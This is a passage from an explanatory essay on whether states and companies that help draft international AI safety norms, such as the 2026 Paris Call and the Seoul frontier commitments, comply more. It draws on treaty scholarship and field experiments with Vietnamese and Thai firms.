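# Does participation in drafting raise compliance with international AI safety norms?

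## What counts as drafting a norm, and what counts as complying with it?

International AI safety norms are rules and principles for how states and companies should build, test and release advanced AI systems. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few states and companies usually write the first version, and others then come under pressure to accept it. Diplomats and scholars often argue that actors keep the rules they helped write, so including more of them in drafting would raise compliance. Whether that is true depends largely on what "drafting" and "compliance" mean, because each word covers several different things.

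One recent case is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting that French president Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, disclosure of known risks, and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave an early list of six governments, ten companies and four civil-society bodies, and the statement remained open to new endorsements. A day later, the Dutch copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), listed nine companies and nine governments, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which were new. About 50 people joined the talks, including US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). But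 the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The British government now wants to take international AI norms to the 2027 meeting of the G20, a forum of large economies, as Libnanews reported in *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Governments that had no part in drafting the Paris text might then face norms that others wrote.

The lists of signatories don't show who drafted the declaration. Bessent took part in the talks although his government didn't sign, and the declaration doesn't show whether officials from Sierra Leone, which did sign, helped write it. The wording also differs between copies. The host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version both include verification among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian version lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management.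 Someone may have pressed for verification to be added late in the drafting, or Canada may have posted an earlier draft.

### Degrees of participation

Participation in drafting, or co-authorship, means contributing to a rule's text before its adoption. The best-known account of how unequal participants' positions can be is Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which is about American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes. It sorts participation into eight rungs by how much power people have over the outcome, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. A government at a summit is in a stronger position than the poor residents Arnstein described facing city officials, since it can decline to sign, but her distinction between having a voice and having power still applies.

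The weakest degree of participation is consultation, in which the drafters invite comments and decide alone what to do with them. Arnstein described a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, at which officials asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against items such as a health clinic, and then presented the evening as participation in planning. Consultation can still change a text. Planners in Denver wanted to teach residents to avoid high-priced local shops, until the residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. The planners then worked on credit institutions instead.

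A seat in the negotiations gives more, because its holder can hear the bargaining and speak during it. But Arnstein noted that a few hand-picked members on a board can easily be outvoted. Proposing wording goes further, since the other parties then have to accept, amend or reject a specific sentence. Getting that wording adopted is a separate step, and one that outsiders find much harder to observe, because the history of a clause often isn't preserved the way attendance lists are. A researcher who counts delegations will therefore put a delegate who wrote a key paragraph in the same category as one who never spoke.

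International law also groups major and minor participants together. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), the agreement on how states make treaties, as printed by the UK government, defines a "negotiating State" as one that took part in drawing up and adopting the text, however small its part. The Convention does distinguish a vote from a veto. Ordinarily a treaty text needs the consent of all the states that took part in drawing it up, so each has a veto. At an international conference the default is a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, so a state can argue throughout and still end up with a text it opposed. Unlike participation alone, a veto lets a state keep out any rule it doesn't intend to follow, which matters for compliance. Outvoted states have a smaller remedy, which is to attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies certain provisions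 for themselves, unless the treaty forbids it or the change would defeat the treaty's purpose.

An actor has the most control when it writes its own pledge. In May 2024 sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA). Each promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Each company was to define its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that might include its home government. The UK government's page for the commitments (2024) lists further organisations that had joined by February 2025. These organisations accepted shared text that was already published but still had to write their own thresholds, so a single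 document can involve two very different degrees of participation.

### Stages of adherence

Keeping a rule also happens in stages, and "adherence" covers all of them. The first stage for a treaty is signature, by which a government formally approves the text. Signature does not normally bind the state to the treaty's main duties, although the Vienna Convention obliges a signatory not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while ratification is pending. Ratification, which often needs a parliament's consent, is the later act by which a signatory accepts those duties. A state that never signed can accept them in one step, by accession. The next stage is domestic rules, meaning the laws, regulations and agencies that put the commitment into practice. The last stage is compliance, which is conduct that matches what the rule requires, whatever the reason for it.

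Each stage involves different decision-makers and different burdens. A minister can sign in an afternoon, but ratification may need a parliamentary majority, and compliance may need companies to spend money. If co-authorship made ministers keener to sign, we would still know little about how parliaments would vote. Success at one stage often doesn't lead to success at the next. The United States, for example, had signed but not ratified the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity when the legal scholar Raustiala (2000) discussed it in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*. The stages also don't always come in order. Raustiala pointed out that economic collapse brought the former Soviet states into perfect compliance with many environmental treaties without any new laws or inspections, because factories that had stopped producing had also stopped polluting.

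The stages also depend on the kind of instrument. A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, binds the states that consent to it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it, such as the Seoul commitments or the promises that companies gave the White House in 2023. A company has nothing to ratify, so its adherence consists only of signing, writing internal policy and changing conduct. A technical standard is a detailed specification, usually written by expert committees, of how to do or measure something. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Standards become binding when a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. The Paris signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so the companies among them have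 promised to follow standards that others will write.

### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance with a treaty can be high even when the treaty has little effect. For most of the history of the international whaling treaties, governments set the total catch quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect, although Soviet fleets may have used falsified data to exceed the quotas substantially. But the treaties had almost no effectiveness, which Raustiala defines as the degree to which a rule produces desired changes in behaviour that would not otherwise have happened.

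A rule can also be effective while most people break it. Drivers routinely exceed speed limits, but when Montana replaced its numerical daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent within months, though most of the fast drivers came from other states. Los Angeles failed American ozone standards year after year, but the number of days over the limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated total of under 60 by 1999. Other causes may have contributed to both changes, as Raustiala acknowledges, but a compliance rate alone would not have shown either change.

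A norm can be effective in this sense without solving the problem. An AI company that publishes its safety framework on time has complied with the norm. If the company tests its models more thoroughly because it promised to, the norm has been effective, but a competitor that never signed could still produce a dangerous model.

These distinctions matter to the claim about drafting because drafters choose how demanding the rule will be. Raustiala observes that governments, by fixing the content of treaties together, largely determine their own compliance rates in advance. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes the same point with the example of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds that orchestras in her district, which have lost three quarters of their rehearsals, make no more mistakes than those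 in a rival district. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestras may have switched to easier music. A treaty rule's depth, the extent to which it requires parties to depart from what they would have done without it, corresponds to the difficulty of the music.

Depth also determines how much enforcement a rule needs. Downs and colleagues illustrated this with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. Each gains from mutual cuts but is tempted to cheat, and the only deterrent is the threat that the other will raise its tariff again for some number of periods. As the cuts deepen, the temptation grows faster than the benefit. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a threat of only two periods of retaliation. Even if retaliation never ended, the deepest cut the two could sustain would be about 37 percent. The numbers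 depend on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning applies to any rule that requires restraint. Compliance with a shallow rule is therefore poor evidence that actors would comply with a deep one, and the thresholds that AI companies write for themselves could be shallow or deep.

### Selection and treatment

If drafters do comply more than non-drafters, the gap could reflect a selection effect, meaning that different kinds of actor choose or are invited to draft, or a treatment effect, meaning that taking part changes an actor's conduct. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) illustrates the difference with a badly run drug trial. If patients decide for themselves whether to take a new medicine, the sick will take it and the healthy will not, so comparing the two groups afterwards cannot separate the effect of the drug from that of the illness. Doctors avoid this by randomly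 giving some sick patients the drug and the rest a placebo, but nobody can randomly assign treaties to countries.

Von Stein's example was Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, in which states promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. Signatories restrict such payments less than other states do. But among the countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent, beginning about four years before signature. The Fund tended to encourage countries to sign after they had removed their restrictions. Von Stein concluded that the commitment had little effect of its own.

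Simmons and Hopkins (2005) disputed this in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They argued that a treaty can both screen out unwilling governments and restrain those that join, and that a government may reform early because it intends to sign. Simmons had earlier put the effect of signing at up to 27 percentage points, against about 13 with von Stein's method. When Simmons and Hopkins held the other modelling choices fixed, correcting for selection removed only about four points. Most of the difference came from technical decisions, such as how to account for the time since a country's last restriction. When they compared signatories with otherwise similar non-signatories, they found an effect close to the original one. The two sides used largely the same data, so estimates of this kind deserve caution whether they are large or small. Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power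 of Treaty Commitment*, also found serious limitations in earlier methods of dealing with selection.

The dispute concerned signing, and the effect of drafting is harder still to establish, because willing states may be more likely both to attend a negotiation and to sign what comes out of it. Participation can also raise compliance without changing anyone's conduct, as when a company persuades the others to adopt a rule it already satisfies. Measuring only compliance rates would make this look like a success for co-authorship.

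Experiments deal best with selection but are the furthest from AI diplomacy. Researchers can give some people or firms a say at random, so prior willingness cannot explain a difference between the groups, but employees and small firms are very different from governments. Statistical studies of treaties concern states directly but have the problems that von Stein described. European Union law is useful because governments that lost a vote, or joined after a law's adoption, still have to comply with it, but they do so under courts that no global AI norm has. Aid programmes allow a comparison between reforms that governments chose and reforms that lenders required, which is closer to the position of poorer states than to that of the United States or China. Research on norm localization, in which local actors rework an outside norm to fit local beliefs and practices, follows states that were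 absent from the drafting, mostly through case histories. The record of AI commitments since 2023 concerns the right actors, but it covers only a few years and a small number of companies, none of which was chosen at random to take part.

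## Why might helping to write a rule lead to compliance?

Drafters might keep a rule because its text already suits them, or because they accept how it was made. Their officials might understand it better than outsiders do, or feel personally committed to it. But drafters could also comply more often even if drafting had no influence on them. States already willing to comply may be more likely to take part, rich states may have both large delegations and capable regulators, and the drafters may have chosen a rule that was easy to keep. These explanations imply different patterns in who signs, who ratifies and whose conduct changes, so researchers can in principle use evidence to distinguish between them.

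### A text that suits its authors

Suppose governments are negotiating a duty to report serious AI incidents, and one of them already requires companies to report within 15 days. If its delegates persuade the others to adopt the same deadline, that government will comply from the start without changing its law. A government that wasn't at the talks and whose law allows 30 days will have to change its law to comply.

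In *On Compliance*, the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that a state need not join a treaty that goes against its interests, and that negotiation is meant to accommodate the interests of those who take part. If violations are endemic, they argue, the original bargain probably failed to reflect the interests of the states bound by it. Even weak states can win changes. In the United Nations talks on the law of the sea, a caucus of landlocked and geographically disadvantaged states, including Nepal, Uganda and Switzerland, held a crucial strategic position.

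A good fit can be lost when a government changes. The United States had sponsored the same talks, and the text may have suited the administration that negotiated it, but a new administration found the treaty unacceptable and rejected it. Chayes and Chayes also accepted that a state that gave ground in a compromise may later look for a way out.

A state that helps draft a rule can make it fit the state's own practice in two ways. It can propose a cheaper method of reaching the same goal, which also helps other states if they adopt it, and compliance then rises without making the rule less ambitious. Or it can strike out whatever would have required it to change, in which case compliance rises but its behavior stays the same. Researchers could test for fit by comparing clauses within one treaty. If fit explains compliance, drafters should comply best with the clauses they proposed, and no better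 than states absent from the drafting with the clauses they opposed. If drafters comply equally well with both, fit cannot be the whole explanation.

### A process that seems fair

People sometimes obey rules they dislike because they accept how the rules were made. The psychologist Tom Tyler has studied this mainly in people's dealings with police and courts. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, describe legitimacy as trust in authorities and a sense of obligation to obey them, and warn that threats can undermine people's own commitment to rules. They explain that people judge fairness partly by how authorities decide, including whether people have a voice and whether the decision-maker is neutral, and partly by whether authorities treat people with respect. Tyler (2015) wrote that a chance to help design policing policies is one of the things that make policing seem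 legitimate. Tyler (2003), in *Procedural Justice, Legitimacy, and the Effective Rule of Law*, writes that people are also more likely to follow rules over time if they "buy into" the decisions.

In drafting, the idea is that a participant who speaks and sees others take the argument seriously will conclude that the outcome deserves respect, and so will comply even where nobody is checking. A participant who loses the argument can still reach that conclusion, which distinguishes this explanation from fit, but one who is ignored may not. In *The danger of not listening to firms*, Malesky and Taussig (2017) found that taking part in designing a regulation raised compliance among Vietnamese firms only if they thought the government was responsive, and otherwise lowered it.

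The weak part of the argument, though, is the step from individuals to governments. A delegate may come home feeling that the others listened, but the finance minister who has to fund compliance took no part in the drafting, and neither did the parliament elected three years later.

The international lawyer Franck applied Tyler's findings to states in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*. He described legitimacy as the quality that leads people to believe a rule is fair because its makers followed "right process". Legitimacy matters more between states than within them, since the international system has few ways to force compliance. Franck listed four indicators of it. Determinacy is the clarity of the text. Symbolic validation is the signs of authority that surround a rule, such as ritual or great age. Coherence means that the rule treats like cases alike and fits with other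 rules. Adherence means that it connects to the community's accepted procedures for making rules.

In Franck's account, states are bound by their consent and by the ground rules that come with belonging to the community of states. He does not list authorship among the factors that encourage compliance. A government that accedes to a treaty twenty years after the negotiations has consented as fully as a founder. Franck's theory therefore supports asking states to agree to rules, and writing those rules clearly, more than it supports giving every state a part in drafting them.

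Drafting by many parties could make a text less clear. The 1958 convention on the continental shelf defined the shelf as the seabed to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that to wherever exploitation was possible. Franck thought the parties had covered over their disagreements with a formula that "established no rule at all". But the long law of the sea talks produced a far more exact definition in 1982, with limits in nautical miles, so a large negotiation doesn't always produce a vague text.

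If a fair drafting process raises compliance, states that argued for a position and lost should comply more than similar states that did not take part. Randomized experiments can test this prediction only with people and firms.

### Knowing the rule in advance

Chayes and Chayes belong to what other scholars call the managerial school, which treats most violations as problems to solve and sees little use for punishment. They thought governments seldom break treaties on purpose. In their view, violations more often happen because the language is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or expertise to do what it promised, or the required changes take longer than expected.

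Drafting might help with all of these. People who were present know what a disputed phrase was supposed to cover, and they find out early which agency will have to do the work. Before the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, the US State Department wrote the American position and cleared it with the Commerce and Energy Departments, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several other bodies. The first international conference on the subject had taken place eight years earlier, so many of the officials who would have to carry out an agreement had been working on the issue long before the agreement existed. Chayes and Chayes also described negotiation as a learning process in which governments may find that they had misjudged their own interests. Of the claims for drafting, this one most clearly describes a treatment effect.

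Preparation needs staff, however. Chayes and Chayes noted that developing countries, whose ministries often struggle to coordinate, may rely more on the judgment of whoever represents them at the talks. Taking part might then teach one diplomat a great deal without teaching the responsible ministry anything. Four years after governments signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of those chemicals, as the treaty required. Most of the rest were developing countries, and an expert group concluded that they lacked the necessary knowledge and technical skill. The remedy was assistance, which a state can receive whether or not it helped write the treaty. If training and money bring late joiners up to the drafters' level, then drafting is only one way to learn, and perhaps an expensive one.

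Knowing a rule well also helps a government avoid it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, banned import quotas. When American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese competitors, the Nixon administration's lawyers invented an arrangement under which private Japanese producers nominally volunteered to limit their sales. The Reagan administration later argued for a broad reading of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which an earlier American government had negotiated, so that it could develop and test a space-based system. Congress insisted on the traditional reading. So the managerial account predicts that drafters will comply better with complicated rules, but only when they want to.

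### Negotiators' personal stake

In GATT's first decade, its meetings resembled a reunion of the people who had drafted it. The trade lawyer Robert Hudec, quoted by Chayes and Chayes, wrote that breaking rules these officials had helped to write "could not help being personally embarrassing" for them. Chayes and Chayes added that officials who prepare a negotiating position often go on to run the treaty, so what they say in negotiations may cause them trouble later. Such an official might argue for compliance inside the ministry partly to avoid explaining a breach to old colleagues abroad.

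This kind of effect depends on particular people, so it should weaken as they retire or change jobs, and be stronger where negotiators later hold senior posts. GATT's later record fits that pattern, but it also fits other explanations. The European Community subsidised oilseed producers, the United States restricted sugar imports and Japan restricted beef and citrus. Downs and colleagues attribute these cases to the political rewards of protecting domestic producers. Perhaps the drafters' embarrassment had faded by then, or perhaps it was never strong enough to outweigh pressure from farm lobbies. Hudec described a small circle of officials without a comparison group, so statistical studies of diplomats and their ties are needed to show whether the effect is general. Companies may have a similar problem, since the policy staff who negotiate a safety pledge don't usually decide when a model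 is released.

### How a gap can appear when drafting does nothing

An invented example shows how large a selection effect can be. Suppose 50 of 100 states are predisposed to comply with a new rule. Whatever happens at the negotiations, 80 percent of the predisposed states will comply, and 30 percent of the others will. Suppose also that 70 percent of the predisposed states help to draft the rule, but only 20 percent of the others do.

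| | Drafters | Drafters that comply | Non-drafters | Non-drafters that comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predisposed states | 35 | 28 | 15 | 12 |
| Other states | 10 | 3 | 40 | 12 |
| All states | 45 | 31 (68.9%) | 55 | 24 (43.6%) |

Compliance is 25 percentage points higher among the states that helped draft the rule, although drafting did not change whether any state complied. Inviting the 55 absent states to help draft next time would therefore leave overall compliance at 55 percent.

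A researcher who could see each state's disposition would compare drafters and non-drafters with the same disposition and find no gap, but dispositions are hard to observe. Suppose the researcher guesses them from past behaviour and is right 80 percent of the time. Among the states classed as willing, drafters would still comply at 76.7 percent and non-drafters at 60 percent. Among those classed as unwilling, the figures would be 53.3 and 34.3 percent. Adjusting for this imperfect measure would remove only about a third of the false gap.

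The bias can also run the other way. Governments that dislike a proposed rule have good reason to attend and try to weaken it. If the proportions were reversed, with 20 percent of the willing states drafting and 70 percent of the unwilling, drafters would comply at 41.1 percent and non-drafters at 66.4 percent, and drafting would appear to reduce compliance. Comparing how drafters and non-drafters behaved before the negotiations began would help, because a selection effect should already be visible then, as it was among the countries that lifted their payment restrictions before signing the IMF's Article VIII.

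Power could also produce a compliance gap between drafters and non-drafters. Rich states can send large delegations and afford the inspectors and laboratories that compliance requires. If power is the explanation, drafters and non-drafters with similar resources should comply equally well. But power also makes it easier to break rules. For decades, large states could easily obstruct GATT's dispute panels. The leading naval powers negotiated limits on their fleets in the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s and had plenty of capacity to keep them, yet all of them violated the treaty, according to Downs and colleagues. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent.

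### The depth objection

Drafters can also achieve high compliance by writing a shallow rule. The managerial school, as Downs and colleagues described it, had found that states generally comply with treaties despite weak enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues objected that states may have been avoiding any agreement that would need enforcing.

Much of their evidence came from arms control. The first Soviet-American agreement on strategic weapons froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and left both sides free to improve their missiles. The second allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. They saw the Montreal Protocol as shallow too, because most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. In trade, by contrast, enforcement had grown stronger as commitments deepened.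 Under GATT, either party to a dispute could veto a panel's report, but under its successor, the World Trade Organization, a report takes effect unless every member rejects it.

Their most instructive case is oil pollution from tankers, because the managerial school had used it as a model. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance was almost perfect, even though the tanks were costly and reduced cargo space. Better transparency helped, since a missing tank is easier to spot than a discharge at sea. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

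Downs and colleagues acknowledged cases that didn't fit. For example, the treaty that cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent at the end of the Cold War looked deep and had no enforcement provisions. But they doubted how deep it was, since the Soviet system whose arsenal it restricted soon ceased to exist.

Adding drafters can weaken a rule, because each new participant may insist on removing a requirement it cannot meet. The plan to clean up the Mediterranean reached consensus by dropping any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution then increased. Downs and colleagues suggested that a regime might do better to admit only states that won't often need to break its rules, which is one reason to start with a small group and admit others later. But they said they didn't know whether states had to choose between a strict rule and a wide membership.

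In 1993, Chayes and Chayes conceded that negotiators often settle for the lowest common denominator, but argued that a weak agreement can be the beginning of serious attention to a problem, as governments start with modest duties and tighten them with experience. The 1985 ozone convention required only cooperation in research and similar activities. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required a 50 percent cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by that date. Controls on air pollution between European countries developed similarly, from a general promise in 1979 to a 30 percent cut in sulphur emissions and then limits on nitrogen oxides.

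Chayes and Chayes thought nobody could measure the general level of compliance, so they did not rest their case on high compliance rates either. They asked, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treated the tendency to comply as a working assumption, so the objection that the statistics are biased is a bigger problem for other managerialists than for them.

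Both sides cite the ozone treaties, but they disagree about what would have happened without the negotiations. If companies would have abandoned the chemicals anyway, the tightening only reflected plans they already had. If the early talks, though weak, changed what governments and companies thought they could do, then participation had a real effect that a compliance rate for 1985 could not have measured. The tighter wording fits both explanations, so settling the question would require knowing what producers planned before each round of negotiation.

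Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues later tested part of this dispute in *Is There a ‘Depth versus Participation’ Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, using data on more than 200 global environmental treaties since 1950. Treaties with more specific obligations attracted slightly fewer ratifications, but the difference was not statistically significant. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect either, while treaties that offered assistance attracted substantially more ratifications. This is some evidence that demanding treaties needn't drive states away. But a specific obligation can still be shallow, as the old whaling quotas were, and ratification doesn't show that a state changed its conduct.

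### What to look for in the evidence

The depth objection differs from the idea that a text suits its drafters. Drafters and non-drafters should both comply at high rates with a rule that is easy for everyone, whereas a rule tailored to its drafters should require most of the adjustment from states that were absent. Several explanations can be true of the same treaty, and researchers can rarely separate them by counting only signatures. In the table, "more" and "better" compare drafters with states that did not draft.

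| Explanation | Signature | Ratification | Conduct | Strictness of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text suits its authors | Drafters sign more | Drafters ratify more, with few laws to change | Drafters comply better but change little | Easy for the drafters, possibly hard for others |
| The process seems fair | Drafters sign more, even after losing an argument | Drafters ratify more only if parliaments also see the process as fair | Drafters change their conduct, even on clauses they opposed | No clear prediction |
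| Drafters understand and prepare | Little difference | Drafters ratify sooner | Drafters do better on complicated rules, until others learn or get help | Clearer and more workable, not necessarily weaker |
| Negotiators have a personal stake | Drafters sign more | Drafters ratify more while their negotiators have influence | Drafters do better at first, and the gap fades as negotiators leave | No clear prediction |
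| Willing states choose to draft | Drafters sign more | Drafters ratify more | Drafters were already closer to the rule before talks began | Stricter if willing states dominate |
| Powerful states draft and can afford to comply | No clear prediction | Drafters with capable administrations ratify sooner | The gap disappears among states with similar resources | Suits the powerful |
| Drafters write shallow rules | Most states sign | Most states ratify | Nearly everyone complies and few change course | Weak |

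## Do people and firms obey more when they are randomly given a say?

If a lottery decides who takes part in drafting, willing actors cannot select themselves into it. In the invented example of 100 states, a lottery would have put states already inclined to comply into both groups in roughly equal proportions, and about 55 percent of each group would have complied. A large gap could then come only from drafting itself or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance is likely to produce. Random assignment also tends to balance traits that nobody has thought to measure, which statistical corrections of treaty data cannot guarantee.

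Researchers can randomly offer a firm the chance to comment, but they can't make it comment, so they usually measure the effect of the offer rather than the effect of commenting. If more firms drop out of one group than another, the groups may no longer be comparable. The results apply most directly to the kind of participant that agrees to enter an experiment. Governments don't enter these experiments, so the evidence comes from factories, hotels and students.

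### The experiment in Vietnam

Malesky and Taussig (2019), in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, tested the idea on firms around Hanoi. Vietnam's labour ministry was drafting a regulation to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals. The Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association with close ties to the state, agreed to collect firms' views on it. Of the 18,701 firms on a tax list, the researchers found 2,635 that were active and used chemicals, and 1,200 of those agreed to take part. Most were small firms, the kind that seldom have contacts in a ministry.

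Between October 2014 and January 2015, interviewers visited every firm and asked managers what they thought of regulators. The 388 firms assigned by lottery to the placebo group then watched a seven-minute video about the chamber's work, which gave no details of the draft. The 295 firms in the information group received the draft by post, with a summary of 11 clauses likely to cost them money or effort, and watched a video explaining those clauses. The 517 firms in the participation group received the same material and then answered questions about what each clause would cost, how good it was and how the ministry could improve it. They later received a report on how the draft had changed. The information group knew about the rule but had no say in it, so comparing it with the participation group separates the effect of being asked from the effect of knowing about the rule.

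About 13 months later, the chamber offered every firm a free visit from a chemical safety expert who didn't know the design of the study. Roughly 30 percent of each group had dropped out by then, leaving 830 firms. Each manager met the expert, answered a second survey and then decided whether to let the expert onto the factory floor. Experts who got in judged the firm on ten clauses, because the ministry had dropped one of the original 11. A firm's compliance score was the share of relevant clauses it met, and a firm that refused the visit scored zero.

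| | Placebo group | Information group | Participation group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms interviewed again | 265 | 205 | 360 |
| Had heard of the draft | 20% | 45% | 58% |
| Let the expert in | 60% | 58% | 66% |
| Average compliance score | 36% | 35% | 40% |

Opinions of the government improved in all the groups. The share of managers who agreed that officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them rose from about 50 to 73 percent in the participation group, and from 52 to 69 percent among the other firms. The extra rise of 6.8 percentage points was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but only at the 10 percent level in a simpler model. Malesky and Taussig also caution that it rests on a single survey question.

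Malesky and Taussig put more trust in the decision to admit the expert, because a manager with something to hide took a risk by letting the expert in. After adjustment for size, sector and location, participation firms were 9.3 percentage points more likely than information firms to admit the expert. The standard error was 3.1 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 15 points. However, they had not listed access as an outcome in the plan they registered beforehand. Researchers register such plans so that they can't choose whichever outcome looks best.

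The participation group scored 5.5 points higher on compliance than the information group, with a standard error of 2.2. Malesky and Taussig describe this as the gain over the placebo group, and so does *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that funded the work. But Malesky and Taussig's equation compares participation with information alone. The appendix to *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies* compares each group directly with the placebo group, and there the gain in compliance was 3.8 points with a standard error of 1.8. It fell to 2.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance, once they allowed for differences between individual experts. The gain in access over the placebo group was 7.6 points and held up better.

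### Did the factories become safer?

The compliance score combines whether a firm admitted the expert with what the expert found. Dividing each group's average score by the share of its firms that admitted the expert gives about 60 percent for all three groups. So inspected participation firms were no more compliant than other inspected firms, and their group's average was higher because more of its firms admitted the expert. Some factories may still have become safer. If the invitation to comment persuaded less compliant firms to admit the expert, those firms would have lowered the average among inspected firms and hidden improvements elsewhere.

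To test how much the zero scores mattered, Malesky and Taussig gave the unseen firms invented scores, raised these step by step, and recalculated the effect each time. The gain over the information group remained statistically significant as long as unseen firms met no more than 32 percent of the clauses on average, about half the rate in the factories that experts visited. It disappeared when unseen firms met about 60 percent. Another method, which calculates the best and worst cases consistent with the difference in access, gave a range from a gain of 7.8 points to a loss of 5.9. In districts where more than 80 percent of firms let the experts in, the estimated gain was about 6 points, but those districts had only 207 firms and the result could be due to chance.

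The gains were also uneven. After a correction for testing ten clauses at once, only the gains on the lightning protection and washing facilities clauses were significant at the 5 percent level. The experiment is therefore good evidence that asking firms for their views made them more willing to deal with inspectors, but weaker evidence that it made their factories safer.

Information firms were more than twice as likely as placebo firms to have heard of the draft, but they were not detectably more likely to admit the expert or to comply. This counts against the idea that drafters comply because they learn early what a rule requires. However, information firms rated their understanding of the draft at only about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, so a thorough briefing might have done more.

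### Comments, changes to the text and governments that don't listen

Only 28 percent of the participation firms made a comment clear and substantial enough for the ministry to use. When Malesky and Taussig removed these firms, along with similar firms in the other groups, the gain in compliance rose to 13.1 points, or 6.4 after allowing for differences between experts. The larger numbers deserve caution, since only about 330 firms were left and firms weren't randomly chosen to comment. But they make it unlikely that the gain came from a few firms that won concessions and then complied with the clauses they had improved.

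The comments changed the text little, leading directly to three revisions. One let firms shield flames from chemicals instead of keeping them ten metres away. More importantly, all the firms faced the same final regulation. A better or weaker text would have affected compliance in every group, so the experiment could not detect whether participation affects compliance by changing the text, which is the most obvious way it might matter. It measured only the effect of offering firms a say.

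*How Do Firms Feel About Participation by Their Peers* (Malesky and Taussig 2019) reports a survey experiment in which 121 managers in Ho Chi Minh City each saw the original and revised wording of 14 clauses, without being told which was which. Eight of the revisions followed input from firms, a broader count than the three changes traced directly to comments, and six followed advice from chemical experts. Managers preferred the revised wording 54 percent of the time when firms had prompted it and 47 percent of the time when experts had. Independent safety specialists judged that three of the eight changes prompted by firms made workers less safe, compared with one of the six prompted by experts. With so few clauses the difference may be due to chance, but it illustrates the depth objection, because a text can become more acceptable and less protective at once. Managers who learned that firms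 like theirs had been consulted thought the state less corrupt, but did not think better of the regulation itself.

Malesky and Taussig found in earlier work on responsiveness that asking for views and then ignoring them may be worse than not asking. They had hoped to test this in the chemicals experiment by randomly varying how the government replied, but too few firms sent usable comments. The evidence for a backlash therefore depends on firms' impressions of the government. A manager who dislikes regulation may both think officials don't listen and ignore the rules, which would produce the same pattern even if being ignored had no effect on compliance.

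In the chemicals experiment, few comments had any influence, yet 91 percent of firms in the participation group said that giving their views had improved their opinion of the regulation. Malesky and Taussig doubted that this goodwill would last if firms came to see consultation as only for show. Their experiment followed a single consultation for about a year, so it could not show how firms respond when a ministry repeatedly consults them and changes nothing.

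A later trial in Thailand tried to make participants feel heard. Hicken, Malesky and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Consultation of Firms and Perception of Government's Regulatory Legitimacy*, recruited 90 small hotels affected by a draft licensing rule. All of them could comment online, and a randomly chosen 43 could also join a video session with a lawyer who helped them improve their comments. The hotels offered the session thought better of the consultation, were more likely to comment, and wrote comments that an independent lawyer rated as more relevant and practical. The evidence that they also thought better of the government as a regulator was weaker, and they were not significantly more likely to expect officials to use their comments. A later version of the paper, *Scaling Effective Regulatory Consultation in Emerging Economies Through Crowdsourced Co-Creation*, described the improvement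 in views of the government as strong. Neither version measured compliance, so the trial supports only the first half of the argument, that better consultation improves opinions.

### Rules chosen by vote

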